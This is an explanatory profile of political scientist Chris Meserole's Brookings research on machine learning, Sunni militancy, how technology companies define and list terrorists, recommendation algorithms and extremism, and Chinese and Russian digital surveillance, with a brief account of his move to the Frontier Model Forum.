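# Chris Meserole's Brookings research on AI, extremism and national security

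## Who is Chris Meserole, and what did he do at Brookings?

Chris Meserole is a political scientist who worked at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, from 2015 to 2023. He has since led the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body. At Brookings he wrote about how technology companies should identify terrorists, how authoritarian governments use and export digital surveillance, and how artificial intelligence might change war. He has a doctorate in comparative politics and political methodology from the University of Maryland, and the CV Brookings posted in April 2020 lists machine learning, network analysis and Bayesian inference among his methods. Before the doctorate he earned two divinity degrees at Yale, which helps explain why religion comes up so often in his early work.

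### His posts and the AI initiative

Meserole joined Brookings in 2015 as a pre-doctoral fellow in its Foreign Policy program. He became a post-doctoral fellow in 2016 and a fellow in 2017, according to a CV that Brookings posted in January 2021. In 2019 he took on a second role as deputy director of Brookings's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, and in 2020 he became the initiative's director of research and policy.

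Meserole's last promotion, to director of the whole initiative, came between September 2022 and June 2023. The Tibet Post's *Tibet bears brunt of the Communist Party's technology-enhanced brutality in recent years* still gives his title as director of research at a congressional hearing on 13 September 2022. By June 2023, the speaker list in Economist Impact's conference press release, *Debating the digital future*, gave his title as director. Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), the transcript of a webinar held that July, gives the same title.

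Brookings set up the initiative in 2018. AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020) reproduces its stated aim, to "advance good governance of transformative new technologies", which it pursued by publishing research and bringing policymakers together with people from the technology sector. Most of the output was not Meserole's. Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* credits the initiative with supporting research across Brookings on AI and discrimination, global inequality and democratic legitimacy, and none of the titles on his CVs deals with discrimination or inequality. The same biography separately credits him with co-leading an international working group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism, testifying on surveillance, and organizing a "track 2" dialogue on AI and national security between the United States and China, meaning talks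 among experts who do not negotiate for their governments. Brookings takes no institutional position in its publications, so the arguments in his papers belong to him and his co-authors. The initiative's director is now Elham Tabassi, whom Lawfare's *Elham Tabassi* describes as a former chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency.

### How he explained machine learning

Nearly everything Meserole wrote at Brookings depends on a view of what machine learning can and cannot do, which he set out in *What is machine learning*, an October 2018 explainer for policymakers. The term covers methods by which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Early AI researchers mostly tried to teach computers to reason in the abstract. Machine learning is based on the idea that much of what people regard as intelligence comes down to judging how likely something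 is. Recognizing a face, for example, means estimating the chance that one has seen it before. Computers are good at such estimates when they have enough data and processing power, but for most of the field's history they had neither.

His main example is a program that detects whether a picture contains a human face. The program is a deep neural network, which is a stack of layers, each with thousands of small calculating units called neurons. In the first layer, each neuron might respond to a line or a curve. Neurons in the second layer combine those into corners and circles, and those in the third might pick out a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye. The final layer looks for something like two eyes and a nose, and the program uses its results to estimate the probability that the picture shows a face.

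The researcher supplies the pictures and chooses the number of layers and neurons, but doesn't tell the network to look for eyes. The network starts with guesses about what each neuron should respond to, checks how well they work, adjusts them, and repeats the process many times. It then outputs a probability, and whoever uses the system must decide how high that probability has to be before acting on it. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones, a trade-off that matters a good deal when the system is used to identify terrorists instead of faces.

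Meserole acknowledged that a network learns only from its training data, so it reproduces the biases in that data and does poorly on cases unlike those it was trained on. People can also fool it deliberately. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may keep a model from recognizing the sign. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, as when a robot arm tries many grips and keeps those that work, but somebody has to define what counts as success. Meserole argued that whether American foreign policy should put security ahead of economic development is a moral or political question that no algorithm of this kind could settle from data.

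Some of his forecasts have dated. He thought there was probably a limit to how intelligent language systems could become if they learned only statistical relations between words, because such a system can link "king" with "queen" without understanding royalty. The large language models of 2026 are deep neural networks that learned from statistical patterns in text, and they write working software and reason through hard technical problems. Whether they understand royalty is still open to dispute, but the practical limit was not where he expected. The argument about goals has held up better because it didn't depend on how capable the systems would become. His advice to policymakers didn't depend on that either. He told them to worry less about how intelligent machine learning might one day be, because the algorithms of 2018 were already enough to change economies and politics.

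### The "French connection" study

Meserole had used statistical modelling himself two years earlier to study terrorism. In late 2015 he and William McCants, a Brookings colleague, began to test common explanations of Sunni militancy against data from many countries. Foreign Affairs published their first results in March 2016, just after the bombings in Brussels. In *The French connection*, McCants and Meserole (2016) took their counts of foreign fighters from the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation and Political Violence and their data on attacks from the University of Maryland's START project, then looked for the national characteristics that best predicted militancy.

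The details of the measure come from a longer account on Meserole's blog, which the journalist Gershom Gorenberg summarized in a column at South Jerusalem. For each of 50 countries, the researchers took the number of people who went to fight in Syria between 2011 and 2014. They divided it by the country's Muslim population, divided it again by the total number of foreign fighters, and multiplied the two results:

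foreign fighter score = (fighters ÷ Muslims in the country) × (fighters ÷ all foreign fighters)

They compared the scores with several dozen variables, individually and in combination. The best predictor was whether a country was Francophone, which they defined as having French as a national language now or in the past. Wealth, education, health and internet access were all weaker predictors. Jordan, Lebanon, Tunisia, Belgium and France scored much higher than the rest, and all but Jordan are Francophone.

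Militancy also rose with youth unemployment, but only where between 10 and 30 percent of young people were out of work, and with urbanization, but only where between 60 and 80 percent of the population lived in cities. A flexible method was useful because a model that assumed a straight-line relationship would blur such effects. The analysis covered more than 1,000 interactions, which are pairs of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate ones. The interactions of French with youth unemployment and with urbanization both ranked in the top 15.

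McCants and Meserole thought language alone could hardly explain why people went to Syria, so they treated it as a proxy for French political culture, especially its strict form of secularism. They called this part guesswork and acknowledged that the findings "may be way off". Enterprise's *The French Connection, Explaining Sunni militancy around the world* (2016) describes a second instalment, published in late April 2016, as a closer look at enforced secularism and national debates over banning Islamic veils. Meserole drew some encouragement from the work of Amarnath Amarasingam, a researcher who had studied sixteen people who left Quebec for Syria. Fourteen of them left after a heated debate about banning the face veil at citizenship ceremonies. *What Can the U.S. Learn from Radicalization in the French-Speaking World?*, a New Yorker article reprinted by the Washington Institute, reports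 that the fighters' relatives described the proposed ban to Amarasingam as a major catalyst.

Within weeks, critics Galbert, Haddad and Rehman argued in *Misconnecting the Dots* (The American Interest, 2016) that countries as different as Belgium, Tunisia and Lebanon do not share a single French political culture. Tunisia's secularism owed more to Arab nationalism than to France, they wrote, and the country kept producing fighters after an Islamist party came to power. Lebanon's political system rests on religious divisions, so it is a poor example for a theory about secularism. These are good points. Their further claim that Hizballah probably sent most Lebanese fighters is weaker, because Hizballah is a Shia organization and its men should not appear in a count of Sunni fighters.

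Belgium posed another problem. *There is more to Sunni militancy than language and culture*, a reply from within Brookings, cited the French scholar Gilles Kepel's observation that most Belgian fighters came from the Flemish-speaking part of the country. This shows how little a country-level variable reveals about the individuals who left, though it does not refute a theory about national laws, which apply to Flemish speakers too. The French diplomat Olivier Decottignies objected that a project meant to explain Sunni militancy around the world had ended up focusing on a couple of European countries with slightly more than one percent of the world's people.

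Meserole took most seriously the criticism that comparing whole countries might miss the role of social networks, since many of the attackers in Europe were of Moroccan descent and came from a handful of neighborhoods. He replied, in the Washington Institute's reprint, that France had about 1.5 million Moroccan immigrants and 1,200 fighters, while Spain had 800,000 and only 75. Belgium and Italy had about half a million each, yet Belgium had supplied more than five times as many fighters as Italy. The comparison is imperfect because the fighter totals cover everyone who left, and France has large Algerian and Tunisian communities as well.

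Forced secularization was the theory's supposed cause, but the variable for it in Meserole's own spreadsheet did not predict much. He pointed out that the variable grouped France with repressive states such as China and Turkmenistan, and suggested that militancy grows where a state imposes secularism but leaves people free to organize against it. He may be right, but he arrived at this idea after seeing the result. Also, with 50 countries and over 1,000 interactions, some combinations will fit well by chance, and the 2016 article reports no test on countries or years outside the original data.

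The most thorough challenge came five years later, when Adam-Troian (2021) argued in *The French (non)Connection* that there was no pattern to explain. He ranked countries by fighters per million Muslims and found Finland, Ireland, Belgium, Sweden and Austria at the top, with France eleventh. He also cited work by Benmelech and Klor that found no detectable effect of national economic conditions on fighter rates, which counts against the result on youth unemployment. Adam-Troian wrongly says that the original study adjusted for total population, when it adjusted for the Muslim population.

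The two rankings differ largely because the number of fighters enters the 2016 formula twice, so a country that sends twice as many fighters from the same Muslim population scores four times as high. By Adam-Troian's figures, France sent 342 fighters per million Muslims and the United Kingdom 256, a gap of about a third. The reply from Brookings gives totals of 1,800 and 760. With those later totals, the 2016 formula gives France roughly three times the British score. Such weighting can be justified, since a few dozen departures can push a country with a tiny Muslim population to the top of a simple per-capita ranking. But France's place among the extreme cases then depends on the choice of measure, while Belgium ranks high either way. The study found a pattern worth investigating, but the idea that French secularism explains it remains a conjecture.

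### A guide to the main works

From 2017 on, Meserole's published work moved towards technology policy. The table lists the main pieces, several of which he wrote with Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar, or Alina Polyakova, a specialist on Russia and disinformation.

| Subject | Work | Published by | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and technology companies | "Terrorism in the Smartphone Era" | Brookings | 2017 |
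| | "Terrorist Definitions and Designation Lists" (with Byman) | Royal United Services Institute | 2019 |
| | "How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism" (with Byman) | Foreign Affairs | 2019 |
| Digital authoritarianism | "Disinformation Wars" (with Polyakova) | Foreign Policy | 2018 |
| | "Exporting Digital Authoritarianism" (with Polyakova) | Brookings | 2019 |
| | Testimony on surveillance of religion in China | US Commission on International Religious Freedom | 2020 |
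| | Testimony on control of religion in China | Congressional-Executive Commission on China | 2022 |
| War and great-power rivalry | "National Security in a Data Age" | Lawfare | 2016 |
| | "Wars of None" | Lawfare | 2018 |
| | "Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma" | Lawfare | 2018 |

### The move to the Frontier Model Forum

On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named Meserole the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded that July to work on the safety of the most capable AI models. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* cites his "deep expertise on technology policy" and his work on the governance and safety of emerging technologies. It mentions his last post at Brookings but not terrorism or surveillance. His job was to help the Forum advance safety research, identify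 good practice, share knowledge with governments and researchers, and support the use of AI on large social problems. In his own statement, Meserole spoke of the need to understand how to develop and evaluate powerful models safely. The same day, the companies and several philanthropic partners announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

Meserole had written for years about the relationship between technology companies and the people who want them to behave differently, and the job put him on the companies' side. By 2024 Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders, according to BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*, which describes the Forum as a non-profit with industry support. He was still its executive director in June 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists' page *Chris Meserole* listed him as the recipient of its AI impact award for industry.

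## How should technology companies decide who is a terrorist?

Terrorists use online services whose owners often know little about terrorism. In *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists*, Meserole and Byman set out how those companies could define a terrorist and how far they should trust others' lists. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper in July 2019 for a research network supported by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Large technology companies founded GIFCT in 2017 to share information on terrorist content.

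Cloud computing lets a company gain tens of millions of users before it has much revenue or many employees. YouTube had 50 million users and 65 employees when a larger company bought it, and Instagram had 30 million users and 13 employees when it was bought. By the time such a company can afford a terrorism specialist, terrorists may already be using its service. Even Facebook, which had more than 150 terrorism analysts by 2017, struggled to keep up.

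Most companies either judge accounts case by case or borrow someone else's definition or list. Judging case by case can be arbitrary. Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, said he "woke up one morning and decided" to drop the Daily Stormer, a white nationalist site, after the 2017 attack in Charlottesville. Meserole and Byman preferred borrowed lists, as long as companies understood the lists' biases.

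### Five criteria and a definition

There is no universal definition of terrorism. Even the members of the United Nations can't agree on one, partly because they disagree about groups linked to liberation movements. But Meserole and Byman found some agreement, mainly among experts and institutions in liberal democracies, on five criteria:

- Terrorists use or threaten violence, unlike dissidents and people who only hold extreme views.
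- They are not part of a state. Other categories, such as war crimes, cover illegitimate violence by governments.
- They deliberately target civilians and other noncombatants, unlike rebels who attack only armies.
- They want to frighten a wider population, whereas most criminals are concerned only with their immediate victims.
- They have a political, religious, ethnic or ideological motive, unlike gangs and cartels.

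They suggested a revised version of Facebook's definition. It covers any non-governmental actor that, for one of the motives above, uses or threatens violence against noncombatants or their property to intimidate a population, government or international organization and have a broad psychological effect on it. Facebook's version covered only organizations, whereas "actor" also includes people who attack alone.

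The Christchurch attacker meets all five criteria. In March 2019 he killed 51 worshippers at a mosque and an Islamic center in New Zealand, after posting a manifesto on 8chan, a forum popular with white nationalists. He broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. The police hadn't known about him, so a list of known terrorists would not have helped Facebook that day. New Zealand later designated him a terrorist. According to GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, the designation let the government criminalize support for him and signalled to companies that they could act more firmly against his video, his manifesto and praise for him.

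Iran's Revolutionary Guard fails the second criterion because it is part of the Iranian military. The United States designated it anyway in 2019. Meserole and Byman acknowledged that the Guard's covert operations abroad could plausibly fit the State Department's definition of terrorism, but thought the designation set a dangerous precedent, since other countries could do the same to branches of the American military. Iran did so in 2020. GIFCT points out that platforms often ban praise for terrorists, and that applying this rule to every designated army would stop ordinary people from praising their own country's soldiers.

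The drug cartels that the United States designated as terrorist organizations in 2025 meet most of the criteria. They aren't states, they kill civilians, and they use violence to intimidate whole communities. They don't meet the motive criterion because they mainly want money. Some also kill officials and candidates to control local government, which makes their motive less clear, but they usually want that control to protect their business.

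In the last two cases an American company can't simply follow the definition, because the law requires it to ban groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organizations, even if scholars disagree with the list. The definition is more useful for deciding about people and groups the law doesn't cover.

### What is wrong with the existing lists

Even with a good definition of terrorism, a company needs to know which groups and people meet it. Meserole and Byman set three tests for a list of them. It should be unbiased, so that everyone who meets the definition is equally likely to appear on it, whatever their ideology. It should also cover the whole world and be updated in near real time. They estimated that a team able to maintain such a list could cost up to several million dollars a year.

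Academic lists were unbiased and global but too slow. The most detailed dataset of terrorist groups came out in 2019, but its data ended in 2016. Lists from civil society organizations were quick, but they were neither global nor unbiased. The Anti-Defamation League, for example, tracks extremist incidents in the United States closely, but its data reflect its mission and include people who have never called for violence.

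Government lists of terrorist groups were global, but they were biased and slow. Authoritarian governments put peaceful opponents on their lists, as China did with the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group. Democracies have better safeguards, but designating a group takes time and political effort, so officials need a motive to do it.

The paper compared the terrorist lists of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which share intelligence and define terrorism in similar ways. Nearly half of the groups appeared on only one list, and just 11 appeared on all five. That count treats six groups on the UN sanctions list as listed by New Zealand; without them, it drops to five. Only three far-right groups appeared on any list, and Canada had added two of them the month before.

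The disagreement among such close allies is good evidence that something other than the definition decides who is listed. The shortage of far-right groups is harder to interpret. Meserole and Byman expected the number of listed groups with each ideology to be roughly in line with the violence its followers commit. But many far-right attackers act alone, so even an unbiased list of organizations would miss them.

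### Who should keep a better list?

Meserole and Byman recommended that companies, academics, civil society and governments build a shared database of possible terrorist actors. Companies could then apply different criteria to the same data and get different lists. In August 2019, Byman worked out the details in *How to create a terrorism designation process useful to technology companies*. A fairly neutral democracy such as Norway or New Zealand would convene a working group with GIFCT. Large companies and, ideally, foundations would pay for it. To avoid accusations of bias, governments would not fund it directly once it was running.

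Byman didn't expect the members to agree about every group, so he suggested several lists. Companies might ban undisputed terrorists such as al-Qaeda outright. For a group like Hamas, which also governs, they might remove propaganda from its military wing but leave up a hospital's website. A third list would cover gray-area groups, which often cross the line in what they say and do but don't clearly belong on either side. Companies might restrict these groups' accounts. A group's status could change if it gave up violence for long enough.

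Tech Against Terrorism's *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) cites the 2019 paper but disagrees about who should decide. The organization, which helps platforms deal with terrorist content, thinks that deciding what counts as terrorism is a political choice that only democratically accountable governments should make. It also has evidence that official designation affects what companies remove. Platforms removed 94 percent of the designated groups' material that it reported, but they removed far-right material much less often, probably because fewer governments had designated the groups behind it.

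Still, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that designation is slow and poorly suited to far-right groups and lone attackers. It wants governments to fix this, for instance by designating lone attackers automatically. Its argument about legitimacy is strongest where a listing would force companies to remove speech. Byman's working group would only advise companies, although he hoped public criticism would eventually push them to comply.

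### Treating white supremacists like jihadists

On 3 August 2019 a gunman posted an anti-immigrant manifesto on 8chan and then attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, killing 22 people by the count at the time. Later that month Meserole and Byman published an article in Foreign Affairs about what companies should do, and Al Majalla also ran it as *How Big Tech Can Fight White Supremacist Terrorism*.

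They mainly proposed that companies treat white supremacist content like jihadist content. Companies had concentrated on the Islamic State (ISIS), partly because its official designation gave them a legal reason to remove its material. The United States doesn't designate domestic groups in the same way. They also thought companies feared a backlash from conservatives, since a crackdown would catch some supporters of President Trump. In response to the free-speech objection, they argued that the First Amendment allows private companies to remove hateful content. This is legally correct, but it doesn't address the concern that a few companies have so much control over public debate.

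Meserole and Byman also said the two kinds of content were no different technically. That is true of known files, which companies can identify by their hashes, short codes that a program calculates from each file. After Christchurch, Facebook hashed the attacker's video so that it and other companies could recognize copies without exchanging the video. Hashing can catch lightly edited copies but can miss heavily edited ones, and users uploaded the video to Facebook more than a million times, often in modified form. New posts are even harder to identify, because white supremacist rhetoric may overlap with ordinary political argument and lack an organization's name or logo.

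Byman (2022) warned in *Content Moderation Tools to Stop Extremism* that a crackdown would also lead some users to spread their hate on more obscure platforms. The El Paso manifesto was originally posted on 8chan, so better moderation at Facebook would not have kept it offline.

To help smaller platforms, the paper recommended that Facebook and others publish the full lists of people and groups they ban, with brief reasons. This would help a small company that wanted to act but lacked the expertise, though it wouldn't stop a site that welcomed extremists. It could also spread one company's mistakes or political bias to many others. In 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still criticizing Facebook for keeping its list secret.

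They also wanted more moderators with better training, pay and status. Facebook had over 200 terrorism analysts and contracted with more than 15,000 moderators, but it had over two billion users. Too few of its moderators could read Burmese, which had made it harder to control violent content in Myanmar. Better moderators would reduce the risk to free speech, because they could tell a terrorist's propaganda from a journalist's report about it.

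Meserole and Byman thought a complete ban on live-streaming was unrealistic and preferred limits. After Christchurch, Facebook began to block people from live-streaming if they had shared terrorist content in certain ways, such as posting a group's statement without context. Most users would never notice such a rule, but it can't stop an attacker who hasn't broken it before.

### Why error rates matter

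The Foreign Affairs article also called on companies to publish their error rates. Companies usually report how much they remove, which shows neither how much terrorist content they miss nor how much legitimate content they take down. Byman later noted that companies have an incentive to remove too much to avoid criticism.

Suppose users write one billion posts, and 100,000 of them (0.01 percent) are terrorist content. A classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, catches 99 percent of these but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 10 million posts.

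| | Terrorist posts | Legitimate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Flagged | 99,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 989,901,000 |

Only about one in every hundred posts the classifier flags is terrorist content, even though the classifier sounds accurate. If the company removed every flagged post, it would delete about 10 million legitimate ones. If it asked 15,000 moderators to check the flagged posts instead, each would have to review more than 670. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.01 percent of legitimate posts, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

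Companies also need to say which error rate they mean. The false-positive rate normally means the share of legitimate posts that a system wrongly flags, which is 1 percent here. Meserole and Byman used the term for the share of removed items that were legitimate, which would be 99 percent if the company removed everything flagged. The public can judge the harm to free speech better from their figure, but a company could publish the other one to make itself look much more accurate.

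### Do algorithms promote extremism?

Besides deciding what to remove, companies use algorithms to choose what to show people. From 2020, Meserole helped lead a GIFCT working group on these algorithms, with members from governments, companies and civil society. The group grew out of companies' promise to review algorithms that might amplify terrorist content, which they made in the Christchurch Call, an agreement that New Zealand and France launched in May 2019.

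GIFCT's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group* (2021), which names Meserole as co-facilitator, covers search engines, recommendations and advertising systems. It describes several ways to exploit them. For instance, extremists might use a "data void" by filling the results for a new search term before reliable sources have written about it.

The group then reviewed 11 studies and found that eight suggested algorithms can amplify extremist content, but the studies measured quite different things, which makes the overall result less clear. In one, a researcher followed prominent Islamist extremists on Twitter and got recommendations for more of them. Another compared the most popular posts in a Reddit group with a random sample, which shows what users liked at least as much as what the algorithm did.

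Some of the more careful studies were less conclusive. Reed and colleagues found that YouTube promoted extreme material but Reddit and Gab did not. Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined four years of web browsing histories and found that recommendations accounted for only a fraction of visits to far-right YouTube channels, and that people didn't move towards more extreme videos during longer sessions.

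The working group acknowledged gaps in the research. Six of the studies looked at YouTube, only two used experimental conditions that accounted for personalized recommendations, and only four came out after YouTube began limiting "borderline" videos in 2019. Nine looked at what extremist material was available, not at what terrorists had watched. The group wanted more research outside the West, common ways of measuring results, and access for researchers to samples of what private algorithms recommend. The report deserves credit for not playing down the eight studies, since companies that run these algorithms took part in the group.

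*Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022) presents a follow-up by Tom Thorley of GIFCT with Emma Llansó and Meserole. They cited newer evidence that, after the 2019 change, YouTube recommended extremist videos fairly infrequently, and mostly to people already hostile towards women and minorities. They also assessed three ways to study the question further, and wanted to redesign one because it didn't protect users' privacy well enough.

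Tech Against Terrorism (2021) found no conclusive evidence that recommendation systems lead to terrorism. Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026), in *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, are more worried, and point to evidence, including Meta's own research, that algorithms have at times led users towards radicalization. These views are compatible, because an algorithm can show someone more extreme material without being the reason that person turns to violence. The studies provide much more evidence that algorithms show people such material than that they cause violence.

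### What companies have adopted

The clearest change since 2019 is in GIFCT's shared database of hashes. At first, companies agreed to include only material from groups and people on the UN sanctions list, which meant mostly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and ISIS. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research arm, explained that this could bias the database even if the UN list was fair, because a group has to attract international sanctions to get on it. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that the manifestos of far-right attackers didn't qualify.

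GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* explains that GIFCT added attackers' own videos in 2019 and manifestos after a review in 2021. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), material can now qualify because of who made it, because an attacker or accomplice made it in connection with an attack that triggers GIFCT's emergency response, or because of its type, such as a manifesto. This achieves much of the equal treatment that Meserole and Byman wanted, though there is no evidence that their article caused it.

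The database held 408,000 distinct items in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Tech Against Terrorism has hashed 213,512 pieces of content from its separate verified archive. Both help smaller companies, but they contain files, while the 2019 proposal was for a database of actors, which could also help a company judge an account whose posts are all new.

GIFCT reports that many companies still defer to government lists to meet their legal obligations, and that some larger companies also use their own definitions. It recommends comparing several lists and checking each government's human rights record, and refers readers to the 2019 paper.

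There has been some progress on error rates. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations that GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025 to make its database more accurate and transparent. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to report indicators of how often their automated moderation makes mistakes.

Companies have followed the advice on moderators less closely. Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Blurred Boundaries*, report that large companies are investing heavily in automated detection while cutting human moderators. They think algorithms alone are poorly suited to extremist content that relies on irony, humor or context. Extremists also use generative AI to produce propaganda faster and in several languages at once, and a new file won't match anything in a database of old ones. Eisenstat and Hendrix describe thousands of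 layoffs among safety staff at the major platforms.

GIFCT has kept growing. Seven companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that it used its emergency response 14 times that year, up from seven in 2024. By November 2026, GIFCT had 44 members and reported a record number of emergency responses over the past year (GIFCT, 2026). Part of the increase may come from changes GIFCT made to the procedure in 2025.

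Attacks are also changing in a way that makes the 2019 definition harder to apply. Eisenstat and Hendrix see more violence from individuals who are influenced by harmful online communities but have no clear ideological program. Someone who kills for notoriety would not count as a terrorist under Meserole and Byman's fifth criterion, even if he filmed the attack and posted it as the Christchurch attacker did. GIFCT's emergency response covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so its members can share hashes of such a video without first determining the attacker's motive.

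## How do authoritarian governments use AI, and do China and Russia export their methods?

Authoritarian governments need to know what the public thinks and who might be organizing against them. In July 2020 Meserole spoke about China's surveillance of religious believers to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal body that monitors religious freedom abroad. He said digital technology had made it much easier for governments to learn these things, because the cost of collecting, storing and analyzing data had collapsed. He called the use of such technology to keep a regime in power "digital authoritarianism".

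### From public worship to private belief

The Chinese Communist Party could always close a church or a mosque, but it had more trouble controlling what people did at home because watching them took a great many officers. Meserole argued that cheap cameras and sensors, with machine learning to sort through the data, had removed much of this limit on the party's control.

Cameras inside places of worship let officials punish particular worshippers without closing the building. When a popular church in Beijing refused to install them, the authorities shut it down. Officials can also look for groups that meet in secret by comparing phone locations, vehicle locations and checkpoint logs to see who keeps turning up in the same place.

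Companies such as CloudWalk trained software on large numbers of pictures of religious minorities. The software estimates whether a person on a street camera is, for instance, a Uighur Muslim or a Tibetan Buddhist, and alerts the police. Meserole thought it was probably inaccurate, but police around China were using it anyway. The main problem is that it singles people out for their religion, which greater accuracy wouldn't solve.

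Phones reveal the most about private belief. Chinese authorities monitor messages on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and can make people install software that logs the text, audio and video on their phones. Officials have detained people just for texting verses of the Quran or, in Xinjiang, for having recordings of it.

Meserole's claim about televisions is less well supported. He testified that a national camera program called Sharp Eyes let authorized people view feeds from smart TVs and phones inside private homes. A year earlier, Polyakova and Meserole's *Exporting digital authoritarianism* had described this link as something the program promised. The program's existing apps at that time let residents watch camera feeds and report suspicious activity. The testimony gives no case of officials using a television to watch a family pray.

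### From Tibet to Xinjiang

China tried out many of its surveillance methods in Tibet. In 2011 Chen Quanguo, the party secretary there, divided cities and towns into cells, copying a scheme that Beijing had used before the 2008 Olympics. Each cell had a police unit with access to its video and communications feeds. Tibetans also had to register with internet providers under their real names. Reported protests and self-immolations fell, but Chen had also greatly increased the number of police and party offices, so it's hard to know how much the technology contributed.

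During riots in Xinjiang in 2009, the authorities cut off the internet and text messages for the whole region. By the time Chen moved there in 2016, they could follow individuals. Buses had to carry cameras, and vehicles needed satellite navigation. Police at checkpoints took DNA samples and scanned people's eyes, and residents had to install tracking software on their phones. In 2017 Chen commissioned the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that helps the authorities analyze all this information together.

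Xinjiang's rules against "extremism" are often deliberately vague about which religious behavior they cover, so the police can use camera and phone records that would mostly be useless under a narrow law. Officials can decide to detain a person first and then search the records for something that qualifies, such as a beard, a piece of clothing or a file on a phone, and having more data makes them more likely to find it.

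Meserole cited an estimate that 10 percent of Uighur Muslims had passed through Xinjiang's detention camps, where they suffered forced labor, rape, and forced sterilization and abortion. He wanted the United States to press Muslim countries to speak out, since Saudi Arabia and many others had signed a letter condoning China's policies. He also wanted independent monitors to visit the camps and prisons, and suggested making participation in the 2022 Beijing Olympics conditional on an end to mass repression. The United States sent athletes to the Games but no official delegation.

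### What had changed by 2022

Meserole testified again in September 2022, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's transcript, *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), shows that his concern had widened from two regions to all of China. Rules that took effect that March banned foreign organizations from publishing religious content online in China and required registered religious groups to get a license to stream services. The police, state security and internet agencies issued the rules jointly, so local administrators were no longer mainly responsible for overseeing religion. Covid restrictions had closed many places of worship, which made the internet more important to believers just as the state restricted it.

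Meserole also expected private companies to censor more than the government asked. A company that isn't sure which religious groups are acceptable will remove them all from its app to be safe. Western platforms have a similar incentive to remove too much terrorist content, but a Chinese company risks more if it guesses wrong.

Meserole argued that religious communities survived Mao because the state could seldom reach private worship, and that they flourished again once it relaxed the rules. He saw digital surveillance as a threat to private worship even when nobody is watching, because people who know they could be watched may stop practicing. He acknowledged that China was still far from eradicating unlicensed religion.

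Another witness, Emile Dirks of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said police can't control banned faiths through digital surveillance alone, so officials also visit believers at home. They offer welfare to people who might give up their faith, look for signs of worship, and add what they learn to police databases. Dirks also estimated that police in Tibet had collected DNA from between 919,000 and 1.2 million people since 2016, a quarter to a third of the population.

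Meserole also discussed American companies, saying that Amazon's Chinese site didn't sell Bibles and that Apple kept some religious apps off iPhones in China to comply with Chinese law. He thought Chinese firms had "more likely than not" trained their software for recognizing minorities on Nvidia or AMD chips, but this was an inference.

His new proposals included a temporary bipartisan commission on digital authoritarianism and an office to publish information on how governments use surveillance. He also wanted the United States to fund privacy tools, such as encrypted group video, and teach religious minorities to use them. These tools would probably help people most in countries whose governments want China's system but lack the skill to run it. They would be much less useful to someone in Xinjiang whose phone already carries police software.

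### The Chinese and Russian models

In a 2019 brief, Polyakova and Meserole asked whether authoritarian uses of AI would spread, and described two models, China's and Russia's. China's depends on technology and money. The state uses the "Great Firewall" to filter the internet and block foreign sites, and in 2018 alone it put over $2 billion into facial-recognition companies. One of them, SenseTime, wanted to track people across 100,000 high-resolution video feeds at once. Polyakova and Meserole called the national "social credit" score more an aspiration than a reality.

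Russia started later than China and spent less. Its main tool is SORM, an interception system that the KGB developed for phone calls. Internet and telecom companies must install equipment that sends the government a copy of all the traffic on their networks. The companies can't tell which data the security service looks at. Russia combines this with broad laws against "extremist" content and with pressure on companies, journalists and civil society groups.

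The weakness of this approach showed in April 2018, when Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram. The attempt blocked at least 18 million internet addresses and disrupted banks and transport, but Telegram stayed online. Russians could still use Facebook and Twitter in 2019, though the government has blocked both since 2022.

Polyakova and Meserole thought Russia's model might spread further in the long run because most governments have resources closer to Russia's than to China's. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had already adopted versions of Russia's SORM surveillance system. Russia also exported disinformation to divide and weaken other societies from within, whereas China mostly tried to make itself look good abroad.

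Russia's surveillance system relies on foreign technology. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Authoritarianism With Russian Characteristics?* (2021), Leonid Kovachich, a China specialist based in Moscow, found that the city's surveillance network ran mainly on equipment from American companies such as Cisco, Dell, HP and Nvidia. Chinese companies supplied only a small share, mostly power supplies and hard drives. Moscow spent $53 million on facial recognition in 2019, while China spent more than $5 billion on Sharp Eyes and related projects in 2018. Moscow's cheaper system still allowed police to identify and arrest people who had protested against the jailing of opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

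### Where the export figures come from

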